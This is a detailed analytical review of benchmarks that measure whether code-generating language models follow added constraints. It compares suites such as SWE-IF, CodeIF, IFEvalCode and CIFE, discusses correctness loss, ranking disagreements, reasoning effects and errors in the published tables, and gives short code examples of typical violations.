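The other sound comparison is to give a model the same task with and without constraints. SWE-IF (Zhong et al.) does this with constraints that don't change the required functionality. Putting five of them in a single prompt reduced pass@1 by an average of 5.85% across 31 models on the BigCodeBench tasks and 6.61% across 24 models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. These are relative losses, or about one working program in 17 and one in 15.

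According to the paper's introduction, pass@1 fell for every model, but the detailed results include exceptions. On the BigCodeBench tasks, Claude 4 Opus rose from 51.1% to 52.1%, a gain of about 12 tasks. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-4o mini rose from 22.3% to 25.1%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite also improved. None of the three improved on both sets. Claude 4 Opus regressed by 9% on the LiveCodeBench tasks, and GPT-4o mini regressed by 8% on the BigCodeBench tasks.

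Zhong and colleagues ran four Gemini models five times each on the BigCodeBench tasks to find out how much of this is chance. The standard deviations were mostly below 0.35 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 50.5% to 49.6%, so even this small drop is probably real. They did not repeat the runs for Claude 4 Opus, whose reasoning mode requires more random sampling, so its one-point gain is less certain.

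Some gains may be real, because extra instructions can help a model. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that asking GPT-4o-mini for XML formatting raised its average pass@1 from 78.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests.

SWE-Gate (He et al.) makes the same comparison for both compliance and correctness. It runs every task twice, once with the constraint visible to the agent and once with it hidden, and uses the same tests both times.

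| Model | Working repairs, hidden → visible | Share of working repairs that comply | Both correct and compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% → 74.9% | 54.6% → 70.5% | 41.3% → 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% → 61.7% | 50.7% → 64.2% | 36.3% → 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% → 66.7% | 54.2% → 64.4% | 38.0% → 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 9.2% | 20.8% → 46.4% | 3.3% → 4.3% |

More than half of GPT-5.5's working repairs satisfied the constraint even when the prompt did not state it. Stating the constraint raised compliance by only 16 points, to 70.5%, so the 70.5% rate overstates instruction following. Suites that report compliance only for prompts with constraints do not measure how often code complies without being told to.

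Compliance barely reduced correctness for GPT-5.5, with a difference of two repairs out of 303. GPT-5.4-mini lost 30 working repairs, which cancelled out most of its gain in compliance. He and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Why constraints can break working code

There are several plausible causes of functional regression:

- The constraint makes the problem harder. If each function may have only two branches, a model has to split up logic that it would normally keep together.
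- The model concentrates on the constraint and makes mistakes in the task itself.
- The program works but the evaluation rejects it, as when SWE-IF's `pathlib` constraint clashes with tests that replace `open()`.
- The response exceeds the length limit. This happened to some models on the LiveCodeBench tasks, and constraints could make it more common by prompting longer reasoning.

Average pass@1 can't distinguish these causes. Clashes between tests and constraints probably don't explain GPT-5.4-mini's losses on SWE-Gate, because every task comes with a reference repair that passes both sets of tests.

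In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the extra difficulty that constraints add. For each task a model had already solved, they turned features of its solution into five constraints, one each on method, length, style, keywords and structure. If the working program had 12 lines and used a dictionary, for example, the new prompt could ask for both. The model then tried the task again, and they scored only whether it solved the task. It could have succeeded by writing the same program, which already met the constraints.

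Many models still failed some tasks that they had solved before the constraints were added. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 92.6% of the tasks it had solved before, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 90.1%, and GPT-4.1-mini solved 50.8%. GPT-4.1-mini had scored 90.9% on IFEval, so a high score for following instructions when writing prose doesn't mean that a model can follow them and still write working code.

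This design guarantees that a solution exists, but the constraint may still make the task harder. For example, a program is more difficult to write when it must have exactly 12 lines, even if 12 is a natural length for it. The results for single constraints fit this explanation. The smaller models kept about 87% of their programming successes with a constraint on method or structure, but 74% with one on length and 70% with one on keywords.

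Part of the loss is also unrelated to constraints. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to make them as long as the constrained versions, without adding any requirements. Six models solved an average of 94.6% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 89.4% when the prompt had constraints. The drop from rewording is about half the size of the drop from constraints, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. They didn't run this control on code, so sensitivity to wording could account for much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 7.4% loss. GPT-4.1-mini's loss is probably too large for wording to explain much of it.

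Evidence for divided attention also comes from mathematics. As a language model generates each word, it assigns weights to the earlier words in its context. Qi and colleagues measured how often the words of the constraints were among the most heavily weighted, adjusting for their share of the context. In seven models, this score was higher for failed answers than for successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end of the answer. This is consistent with the idea that constraints divert attention from the problem, but a model might instead put more weight on the constraints because its answer has already gone wrong. An experiment could test this by reducing the weight on the constraints and checking whether the answers improve.

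Qi and colleagues read 50 failed answers and found two main kinds of mistake. Some answers used the wrong reasoning or algorithm, while others had the right core solution but the wrong format or a missing boundary case. On mathematics, models that answered directly made more of the reasoning mistakes, while models that reasoned step by step often failed on format and completeness. If the same holds for code, regression in reasoning models may partly reflect unfinished or badly formatted answers to problems they can solve.

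Researchers could measure the effect of faulty tests in SWE-IF by taking programs that pass the unit tests, editing them to satisfy the constraints without changing what they do, and running the tests again. Any new failures would come from the tests rather than the model.

### Restating a constraint and then breaking it

A model might overlook a constraint, or it might break one that it can repeat perfectly. The papers on SWE-IF, IFEvalCode and CIFE don't test which of these happens, and the closest evidence comes from other tasks.

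*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) had models develop ideas to fit a brief over several turns, then asked them to restate the brief. Their restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, yet models that could restate the brief often broke its constraints. The paper calls this "knows-but-violates" and does not establish its cause. Models may give too much weight to the user's latest message, which would matter less when a programming task and its constraints arrive together in a short prompt.

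*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found a related gap in code. Five models usually recognized an incorrect instruction as wrong when asked to evaluate it, but made more errors when the same instruction was part of a programming task. The models followed an instruction they should have questioned, which is the opposite of ignoring a constraint. But in both cases, what a model can state about an instruction is a poor predictor of what it does when generating an answer.

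Some of these violations may occur because models default to common coding patterns. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, models satisfied more than 99% of constraints that matched the code they would normally write. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against a common pattern, such as putting style settings directly inside a web component. Rewriting the constraints more compactly did not change this gap, so the wording was probably not the main problem.

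*ANCHOR* uses a language model to classify the reason for each violation by a coding agent. The possible reasons include that the agent never noticed the constraint, misunderstood it, gave it up for another goal such as passing the tests, or could not implement it. The classifier has to infer the reason from what the agent did, and an agent that overlooked a constraint can leave the same record as one that noticed it but silently ignored it. Asking the agent to list its constraints before it starts would help distinguish these cases, but doing so could also improve compliance, so a fair test would need comparison runs without the question.

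## How models rank, and whether the rankings agree

The newest model in the papers on these suites is GPT-5, from August 2025, so their rankings are more than a year old. Models from 2026 appear mainly in the suites for coding agents. One exception is the Inspect Evals version of the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Its maintainers ran it on Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026 and added a joint score, which the original paper lacks.

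The table lists the three best compliance scores among general-purpose models in each suite. It leaves out CodeIF-Bench, whose main score also depends on functional correctness, and PACIFIC, where models don't write programs.

| Suite | Newest model tested | What the score requires | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIF, Yan and colleagues | December 2024 | All constraints, about 13 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 44.4% | DeepSeek-V3, 41.4% | GPT-4o, 38.3% |
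| MultiCodeIF, *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* | April 2025 | One constraint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 63.0% | GPT-4o, 62.1% | DeepSeek-V3, 61.3% |
| IFEvalCode, English, Yang and colleagues | April 2025 | All constraints | Qwen3-32B, 24.2% | GPT-4.1, 23.0% | GPT-4.1 mini, 23.0% |
| CIFE, Gunnu and colleagues | April 2025 | All constraints, about 7 | o3-mini, 84.0% | GPT-4o, 65.6% | Qwen3-8B, 63.8% |
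| CodeAlignBench, Python, Mehralian and colleagues | August 2025 | One instruction, given with the problem | GPT-5, 74% | Claude 4 Sonnet, 74% | GPT-5 mini, 73% |
| SWE-IF, BigCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues | August 2025 | All five constraints | Claude 4 Opus, 46.8% | Grok 4, 43.2% | o4-mini, 41.3% |
| SWE-IF, LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues | August 2025 | All five constraints | GPT-5, 41.0% | Claude 4 Opus, 35.2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.6% |

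The SWE-IF scores are for prompts that contain all five constraints at once. GPT-5 scored higher when it received the constraints one at a time, with 48.5% on the BigCodeBench tasks and 50.1% on the LiveCodeBench tasks.

A model's score on one suite does little to predict its score on another. For example, o3-mini satisfied every constraint on 84.0% of CIFE's tasks but on only 28.3% of SWE-IF's BigCodeBench tasks. The models' rankings often differ between suites too, even though rankings should carry over better than scores.

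### Where the rankings disagree

These five models appear in at least three of the suites. The figures are all-constraint rates, and a dash means the researchers did not test the model.

| Model | CodeIF | MultiCodeIF | IFEvalCode, English | SWE-IF, BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.4% | – | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.4% | 61.3% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 62.1% | 20.5% | 20.8% |
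| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 36.5% | – | 20.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 63.0% | 22.6% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3's rank changes the most. It came first on three of CodeIF's four metrics, but 30th of 31 models on SWE-IF's BigCodeBench tasks and last of 24 on the LiveCodeBench tasks. The version is unlikely to be the reason, because the release tested on SWE-IF was later than the one tested on CodeIF. Weak coding ability doesn't explain the low ranks either, since DeepSeek-V3 solved 50.2% of the original BigCodeBench tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o. It may be bad at following SWE-IF's linter rules, or CodeIF's judge may have scored it too generously. Running SWE-IF's checkers and CodeIF's judge on the same answers would help to separate these explanations.

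The order of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o also differs between benchmarks. Claude was ahead on both halves of SWE-IF, while GPT-4o matched or beat it in every language and setting of CodeAlignBench. GPT-4o complied with follow-up instructions in Python 83% of the time, and Claude 64%. CodeAlignBench used a Claude model as the judge, so bias towards the judge's own model family can't explain Claude's low score.

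Some differences are too small to interpret. The five models in the table are practically tied on IFEvalCode, because with 810 questions, each score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The four strongest models on MultiCodeIF are within 2.6 points of one another, and that gap comes almost entirely from one category, code quality, which GPT-4-Turbo judged. Every model's score in that category is a whole percentage, so it probably has 100 tasks. If so, all four models would score between 62.7% and 62.9% without them.

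The suites agree better when the difference between two models is large. OpenAI's o3-mini beat GPT-4o in all three suites that tested both, and Claude 4 Sonnet clearly beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet overall in both suites that tested them.

### Model size

Larger models usually comply more often than smaller ones from the same family. The trend is clearest in the Qwen2.5-Coder models, whose compliance on the English questions in IFEvalCode rose with each increase in size, from 8.5% with 0.5 billion parameters to 16.0% with 7 billion and 20.7% with 32 billion. In CIFE, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters satisfied every constraint on 41.9% of tasks, compared with 58.6% for one with 70 billion.

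But larger models in other families did not always score much higher. Granite-Coder scored between 8.4% and 9.4% on IFEvalCode at all four sizes from 3 to 34 billion parameters. CodeLlama fell from 13.1% with 7 billion parameters to 8.4% with 34 billion. On CodeIF, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model scored 15.3% with 7 billion parameters, 29.4% with 32 billion and 28.1% with 72 billion.

Yan and colleagues describe the Qwen2.5 series as improving with size and the Llama series as the exception. Their main results are nearly the opposite, with Llama rising from 3.4% to 14.5% to 30.7% as the models get bigger. These Llama models come from different releases, so part of the increase may be due to better training.

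Size is a poor guide to rank when models come from different families. On CIFE, Qwen3-8B beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and it beat DeepSeek-Coder-33B by 28 points. Qwen3-8B was also the newest of the three, and the older models had less training in following detailed instructions.

Gunnu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can matter more than size, because o3-mini beat GPT-4o. They estimate that o3-mini has about 3.8 billion parameters and GPT-4o about 175 billion. OpenAI has not published either number, and they cite no source for them, so the comparison is not evidence about size.

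### Open and closed models

Yan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both conclude that closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, follow constraints better than open models, whose weights anyone can download, though their results only partly support this.

By early 2025, the best open models had nearly caught up with the best closed models on three benchmarks. On CodeIF, the open DeepSeek-V3 trailed the best closed model only on the all-constraint rate, by three points. On IFEvalCode, the open Qwen3-32B narrowly beat GPT-4.1 in English, and GPT-4.1 narrowly beat another open Qwen3 model in Chinese. On MultiCodeIF, the best open and closed models were 1.7 points apart.

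The gaps are wider in the two suites where the leading closed model uses reasoning. In CIFE, o3-mini was 20 points ahead of Qwen3-8B, although Gunnu and colleagues tested no large open reasoning model. SWE-IF included some, and Claude 4 Opus beat the best of them, Qwen3-235B, by 46.8% to 31.9% on the BigCodeBench tasks.

On the LiveCodeBench tasks, the gap between GPT-5 and the best open model was 25 points, but this comparison is less fair because Zhong and colleagues excluded seven models, five of them open, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. More than 10% of each excluded model's responses had failed because of service provider errors or the length limit. None of these figures measures the gap in late 2026.

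### Reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Gunnu and colleagues ran Granite 3.3 8B with and without reasoning, which is the fairest way to measure its effect on compliance. Reasoning raised the model's all-constraint rate from 39.3% to 44.9% and its joint score from 15.2% to 20.0%. The difference between o3-mini and GPT-4o is much larger, but those two models also differ in other ways.

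IFEvalCode's results suggest the opposite. Compliance fell sharply on the Chinese questions for all eight Qwen3 models tested with and without reasoning, including Qwen3-32B.

| Qwen3 model | English, without → with reasoning | Chinese, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 12.7% → 4.9% | 14.2% → 5.6% |
| 4 billion | 18% → 10.7% | 21.2% → 3.1% |
| 14 billion | 21.9% → 16.9% | 23.6% → 7.2% |
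| 235 billion | 19.3% → 14.8% | 20.9% → 2.6% |

Yang and colleagues offer no explanation. The largest model's correctness on the Chinese questions rose from 27.3% to 31.7%, which is evidence against one possible cause, that reasoning used up the length limit and cut programs off before they were complete. Unfinished programs would also fail the functional tests.

In the English results, the 14-billion-parameter model's compliance fell with reasoning from 20% to 4% on the PHP questions and from 53% to 17% on the Shell questions, while its average in the other six programming languages rose from 17% to 19%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, also did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on PHP and Shell and slightly better on average in the other languages. On PHP, DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct code for 61% of the questions but complied on only 6%.

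A model that loses track of constraints while reasoning should do so in every programming language. A drop in scores in only two languages looks more like a fault in the check functions, such as mistaking reasoning for code. In Chinese, scores drop in all eight programming languages, so a fault in the check functions would have to be more general. Running the check functions on only the extracted program would show whether they are at fault. Until someone does this, the scores are not good evidence that reasoning harms compliance.

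MultiCodeIF has a similar but smaller puzzle, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring slightly below DeepSeek-V3 (60.4% and 61.3%). The paper gives an output limit of 4,096 tokens for open models, which is short for a model that reasons at length, but DeepSeek-R1 may have had a different limit. According to the paper, the open models ran on a machine with a single A10 graphics card, which could not hold a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, so the researchers must have run it some other way. DeepSeek-R1 also had the best score of all six models on algorithm constraints, which would be surprising if many of its answers had been cut short.

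SWE-IF can't isolate the effect of reasoning because Zhong and colleagues turned it on for every model that supports it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 17.6% on the BigCodeBench tasks, compared with 10.9% for DeepSeek-V3. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no reasoning mode.

### Errors in the published tables

IFEvalCode has the most mistakes. Several rows of results are identical in all 18 numbers, which can't happen by chance:

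- DeepSeek-R1 has the same results in English and Chinese, and so does the smallest Granite-Coder model. The copied DeepSeek-R1 row is probably the Chinese one, since it shows none of the collapse that the Qwen3 reasoning models suffered in Chinese.
- Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B share a row in English. The numbers belong to the Qwen model, because they match the starting point of a separate training experiment.
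- Qwen3-32B has the same English results with and without reasoning. It holds first place in English, so the top of that ranking is uncertain too.

The results for ControlledCoder, the model Yang and colleagues trained themselves, contain a different error. They report an average compliance of 34.2% on the English questions, but the model's scores for the eight programming languages average 28.6%. If the individual scores are right, ControlledCoder would still rank first, but training improved compliance over the original Qwen model by about 8 points instead of the reported 13.5. The text also discusses compliance scores for o1-mini and o3-mini on the Chinese questions, but neither model is in the table.

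Qwen3-8B scored zero on TypeScript for both correctness and compliance, in both human languages, which suggests a technical failure. These zeros pull its average on the English questions below that of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but without TypeScript both models average about 17%.

CIFE's abstract and results disagree. According to the abstract, strong models satisfy over 90% of individual constraints but meet all of a task's constraints only 39% to 66% of the time. In the results, six models satisfy over 90% of individual constraints, and they meet all of a task's constraints 58.6% to 84.0% of the time. The abstract's 66% matches GPT-4o and leaves out o3-mini's higher rate. Its 39% matches Granite 3.3 8B, which satisfied only 82% of individual constraints. The results table is the better source, and it shows that the best model is considerably more reliable than the abstract suggests.

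### Do compliant models win more votes?

Zhong and colleagues asked whether their scores predict which models people prefer. They used LMArena's coding ratings from September 18, 2025, adjusted for the style of the answers. LMArena calculates these Elo ratings from people's votes on pairs of answers, and its coding section had more than 800,000 votes. The larger the gap between two models' ratings, the more often the higher-rated model should win.

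They compared these ratings with each model's pass@1 on the original tasks, its compliance with one added constraint, and weighted averages of the two. The scores and ratings in the paper give the following Pearson correlations:

| Tasks | Models with a rating | Correctness alone | Compliance alone | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 30 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| LiveCodeBench | 23 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

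On the BigCodeBench tasks, the best mix of correctness and compliance had a 40% weight on compliance. This understates the influence of compliance, because compliance varied about twice as much between models as correctness did. With Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the models, the best weight for compliance was 70%.

Zhong and colleagues write that the mix beats either score alone by a clear margin in all cases, but for the LiveCodeBench tasks, the gain in Pearson correlation over correctness alone is only about 0.01. They also chose the weight that best fitted the ratings from options that included 0% and 100%, so the mix could not do worse than either score alone. A fairer test would choose the weight using some models and check it on others.

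Compliance was the better single predictor of LMArena ratings on the BigCodeBench tasks, and correctness was the better one on the LiveCodeBench tasks. From this, the researchers suggest that users care more about constraints in everyday programming and more about correctness in contest problems. But both comparisons use the same ratings and differ only in the test problems, so they can't show that users' priorities differ between the two kinds of work.

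A simpler explanation is the spread of the scores. Nearly all the models solved between 44% and 53% of the BigCodeBench tasks, so they differed little in correctness, while pass@1 on the LiveCodeBench tasks ranged from 22% to 85%.

The paper's strongest claim is that models, especially advanced ones, differ mainly in compliance. Among the 15 highest-rated models, compliance on the BigCodeBench tasks has a correlation of 0.40 with the ratings, while correctness has almost no correlation (0.05). This fits the claim, but with so few models, the true correlation for compliance could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.76. Eleven of these models also have results on the LiveCodeBench tasks, where the correlations are closer, at 0.63 for compliance and 0.52 for correctness.

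Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that voters reward compliance. LMArena users wrote their own prompts, and few probably asked for a particular docstring format or a limit on branches. Developers tend to improve many of a model's abilities at once, so a model that follows linter rules well may win votes because it also explains its code better or understands vague requests.

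## Which kinds of constraint models break

Six of the suites report compliance by type of constraint, for models released up to August 2025. Each suite defines its own types, so similar names can cover different requirements. Error handling in SWE-IF includes choices such as the exception name, while in CIFE it covers what a program does with bad input.

### Easy and hard categories

MultiCodeIF gives the cleanest comparison because each of its basic tasks has only one constraint. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* reports these averages, along with the results of its best and worst models.

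| Category | Average | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, such as language or library | 73.6% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Code context (use the supplied code) | 71.3% | 78.3% | 60.0% |
| Exemplar (imitate an example) | 58.8% | 75.4% | 33.8% |
| Algorithm | 54.7% | 63.0% | 42.4% |
| Scenario | 52.3% | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| Coding style | 51.8% | 58.8% | 44.2% |
| Data structure | 49.3% | 50.3% | 41.8% |
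| Interface specification | 46.8% | 51.7% | 39.9% |
| Code quality | 33.0% | 67.0% | 2.0% |

The paper describes the averages as covering six models, but they match its detailed results only if DeepSeek-R1 is excluded. Including it would change the order only by swapping scenario and coding style.

Code quality ranks last largely because two small models scored 5% and 2% on it. It was the fifth-easiest of the nine categories for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Interface and data structure constraints are a more consistent weakness, since all four larger models scored between 49% and 56% on them.

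The category results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that models satisfy over 70% of explicit constraints but less than 40% of implicit or abstract ones. Code context and exemplar, which the paper labels implicit, are the second- and third-easiest categories. Among the explicit categories, only environment exceeds 70%. Interface constraints, such as requiring a function to return a list, are explicit and concrete, yet they are the second-hardest category.

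Documentation is usually the hardest category in SWE-IF. The table gives the average and range for the seven leading models that Zhong and colleagues highlight, with five constraints in one prompt.

| Category | BigCodeBench tasks | LiveCodeBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Library use | 99% (98–100%) | Too few constraints |
| Error handling | 99% (96–100%) | 98% (92–100%) |
| Logic and code patterns | 85% (71–94%) | 72% (50–85%) |
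| Coding style | 80% (74–90%) | 83% (77–97%) |
| Documentation | 71% (52–81%) | 68% (54–78%) |

Documentation was the weakest category for only five of the seven models, though Zhong and colleagues call it consistently the weakest. OpenAI's o4-mini was the best at documentation, and Kimi K2 did worst on logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for style and the lowest for documentation. A ranking of categories by difficulty therefore depends partly on which models an evaluator tests.

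The near-perfect scores for libraries and error handling are odd, given the difficulty filter described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used for the filter, scored 98% and 96% in these two categories, above the 90% cutoff. The constraints may have passed the filter because they lowered pass@1, as the `pathlib` rule can, or because the filter used a harder set of tasks.

CodeIF and CodeAlignBench seem to give conflicting results for constraints on code structure. In CodeIF, the hardest category is structural control, which requires or bans particular loops, branches and data structures. The 35 models that Yan and colleagues tested satisfied an average of 50% of these constraints, compared with 65% for functions and 64% for classes. Structural control was the lowest-scoring category for 27 of the models. One of them was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73% on structural control and 87% on variables,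 although the paper's text describes it as strong on structural control and relatively weak on variables.

In CodeAlignBench, structural instructions are the easiest to follow. When Mehralian and colleagues gave an instruction along with a Python problem, the ten models followed 74% of structural instructions on average, 57% of semantic ones and 55% of cosmetic ones. GPT-5 followed 90%, 77% and 55%, respectively. Requests about comments or names were therefore at least as hard as requests about the algorithm. Structural instructions also came first in Java and JavaScript, and the differences between types were statistically significant in all three languages. But the significance test treats the models as the sample, so it shows only that the differences are consistent across these ten models on the same instructions. A different set of instructions might give another order.

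CodeAlignBench and CodeIF use "structural" for different kinds of requests. The structural requests in CodeAlignBench, such as using list comprehensions or removing unused functions, are ones developers made after reading similar code. Those in CodeIF come from random templates, and a model must satisfy each one along with about a dozen other constraints.

In CIFE, Gunnu and colleagues found that models had the most trouble with security, privacy and optimization, and did better on input/output and error handling. In CodeIF-Bench, Wang and colleagues found that models working on repository tasks used the surrounding code much more often than they used it correctly. MultiCodeIF's high score for code context may therefore overstate how well models use that context, because its judge only reads the program, whereas CodeIF-Bench runs tests.

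### Typical failures

Yan and colleagues describe three recurring failures in CodeIF answers: the wrong naming style, lines over the limit and banned if statements. Wang and colleagues add the right exception with the wrong message. These invented examples show one of each:

```python
# Constraint: variable names use PascalCase
current_power = volts * amps

# Constraint: no line is longer than 79 characters
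monthly_average = sum(reading.value for reading in readings) / len(readings) if readings else 0.0

# Constraint: no if statements
if country == "FR":
    rate = 5
else:
    rate = 9

# Constraint: if n < 0, raise ValueError with the message "n is negative"
if n < 0:
    raise ValueError("n must not be negative")
```

None of these mistakes requires much programming skill to fix. A programmer could rename the variables, break the 97-character line, copy the message from the prompt, and replace the if statement with a dictionary lookup, `rate = {"FR": 5}.get(country, 9)`. In the CodeIF case, models used if statements even though the instructions favored alternatives such as dictionaries. Neither paper counts how often each failure occurs.

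In a more serious example from Gunnu and colleagues, the task was to write a web service that registers users. It had to reject passwords shorter than 12 characters, check the format of email addresses and store only hashed passwords, which an attacker can't easily turn back into the originals. The model's program accepted any text as an email address or password and stored the password unchanged. It would still register a user with valid details, so a simple functional test could miss these failures.

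The same program satisfied another security constraint by passing values to the database separately from the SQL command, which prevents SQL injection, a common attack. A low average security score therefore doesn't mean that models ignore every security requirement. The instruction also required the program to return the new user's ID, which it failed to do, but this failure is missing from the paper's list of violations.

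### Programming languages in CodeIF

Average results are similar across CodeIF's four programming languages. Only the seven strongest models met every constraint on more than 35% of all tasks, and their rates of doing so vary more by language.

| Language | Per-constraint rate, 35 models | All-constraint rate, 7 strongest models | Share of tasks in the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 61% | 43% | 50% |
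| Python | 59% | 33% | 53% |
| Go | 58% | 39% | 45% |
| C++ | 56% | 41% | 51% |

Java has the highest per-constraint rate in Yan and colleagues' detailed results, although they write that Go does. They also call C++ the most challenging language. C++ does have the lowest per-constraint rate, by two points, but six of the seven strongest models had their lowest all-constraint rate in Python.

CodeIF suggests that C++ is hard because of template metaprogramming (generating code during compilation) and that models differ on Go because of concurrency (running several operations at once). Neither explanation is convincing, since none of its 50 constraint templates mentions either feature.

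A more likely reason is that the templates suit some languages better than others. Java has built-in packages, classes and interfaces, which many of the templates require. Python has no interface keyword, and Go has neither classes nor a while keyword. GPT-4 was supposed to adapt or remove impossible constraints, but some may have remained. The tasks also differ between languages, and Go has fewer hard ones. To isolate the effect of the language, researchers would need to give models the same tasks and constraints in all four. Checkers can also create a gap between languages, as with the very low C# scores in IFEvalCode.

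### Habits from common code

Models may break a constraint because they fall back on common coding patterns. Python programmers normally write variables in snake_case, for example, so a request for PascalCase conflicts with most of the Python code a model was trained on. If this explanation is right, models should break unusual constraints more often than conventional ones.

Researchers have tested this prediction, though not on these suites. The study of compact constraint encoding discussed earlier supports it, but that study covered only six constraints, so the effect may be larger or smaller for other kinds of code.

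CodeIF could provide a larger test of whether models fail more often when a constraint bans a common construct than when it requires one. Its templates include opposite pairs, such as using and not using if statements, but Yan and colleagues report only category averages, which combine the two. The test would need separate results for each template.

### Counting and constraints on the whole program

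Zhong and colleagues think models handle local constraints well. Similarly, *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* attributes low scores to abstract or global properties. Neither paper tests its explanation.

Some constraints give a model many chances to fail, which is one reason to expect this pattern. A program needs only one import to satisfy a library requirement, but a line-length limit applies to every line. If a model keeps each line within the limit 99% of the time, and the lines are independent, a 30-line program complies only 74% of the time. Docstring rules also apply to every function. CodeIF's results fit this explanation. Models satisfied 54% of global constraints, which include limits on line length and on the number of functions, but about 65% of constraints on functions and classes, many of which ask for one item with a given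 name.

Counting may add to the difficulty. Language models write in tokens, chunks of text that often contain several characters, so they don't directly track the length of a line. But some models handle limits well. GPT-5 satisfied 94% of SWE-IF's logic constraints, which include the limit on branches, on the BigCodeBench tasks. Testing the same limit on line length in short and long programs would help separate miscounting from the greater number of chances to fail in a longer program. Coding agents also miss required quantities, as a later section describes.

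### Vague wording

A request for readable code doesn't specify what the evaluator counts as readable. This vagueness could explain the low code-quality scores in MultiCodeIF, but not the low scores for interfaces and data structures, where the requirements are specific.

The cosmetic instructions in CodeAlignBench are a better fit. Many of them are vague or are worded as edits, such as "Remove unnecessary comments from the code." A model given this instruction before it has written any code has no comments to remove and has to predict which ones the judge will count as unnecessary. When Mehralian and colleagues gave the instructions as follow-ups to existing Python code, average compliance rose by 26 points for cosmetic instructions, 20 for semantic ones and 12 for structural ones. However, having code to edit changes more than the clarity of the request. A direct test would give models a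 vague and a precise version of the same request and grade both responses against the precise version.

### Strict judges and checkers

A category can also look hard because it is graded strictly. In MultiCodeIF, the five categories that rely entirely on the judge average 54%, and the four that rely mainly on checkers average 55%, so the judge is not obviously stricter than the checkers overall. It could still be too strict on code quality and too lenient on code context.

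The checkers may partly explain the low interface scores. Python and JavaScript functions don't have to declare a return type, so a checker that reads only the syntax tree may fail a function that does return a list. The strict docstring checker described earlier may also lower SWE-IF's documentation scores.

Mehralian and colleagues compared their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with people, and the two agreed on 26 of 30 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they tried as a second judge, agreed with Claude 82% of the time. They don't break down these disagreements by type of instruction, so the low cosmetic scores could partly reflect stricter grading of those instructions. Researchers could measure how much of the difference between categories comes from grading by having people label a sample of answers in each category.

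## What happens as constraints accumulate

If a model satisfies each of n constraints with probability p, and its success on one doesn't depend on its success on the others, it satisfies all of them with probability

$$p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^n$$

A model that satisfies each constraint independently 95% of the time would fully comply on 60% of tasks with ten constraints and 36% of tasks with twenty. Because this all-constraint rate falls even when the model handles each constraint as well as before, the fall is weak evidence that long lists confuse models. A fall in the per-constraint rate would be better evidence, since it would mean that the model breaks constraints it would have followed on their own.

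### Failures that cluster

The table compares this calculation with published results. For MultiCodeIF, it uses tasks with four constraints.

| Suite and model | Per-constraint rate | Constraints | All-constraint rate if independent | Reported all-constraint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIF, DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 12.9 | 8% | 41.4% |
| CodeIF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7% | 12.9 | 2% | 44.4% |
| MultiCodeIF, GPT-4o | 42.4% | 4 | 3% | 18.8% |
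| CIFE, GPT-4o | 92.4% | 7 | 58% | 65.6% |
| CIFE, o3-mini | 96.7% | 7 | 79% | 84.0% |
| SWE-IF, BigCodeBench tasks, Claude 4 Opus | 85.6% | 5 | 46% | 46.8% |
| SWE-IF, BigCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 | 81.8% | 5 | 37% | 34.4% |

On CodeIF, DeepSeek-V3 fully complied about five times as often as the calculation suggests, so its failures must cluster in some of the tasks. For example, a model that satisfies 98% of the constraints on half of the tasks and 66% on the other half has a per-constraint rate of 82%, but it fully complies on 39% of tasks, almost all in the first half. Differences in list length also raise the reported rates, because short lists are much easier to satisfy in full. But length alone would explain DeepSeek-V3's result only if a typical CodeIF list had fewer than five constraints.

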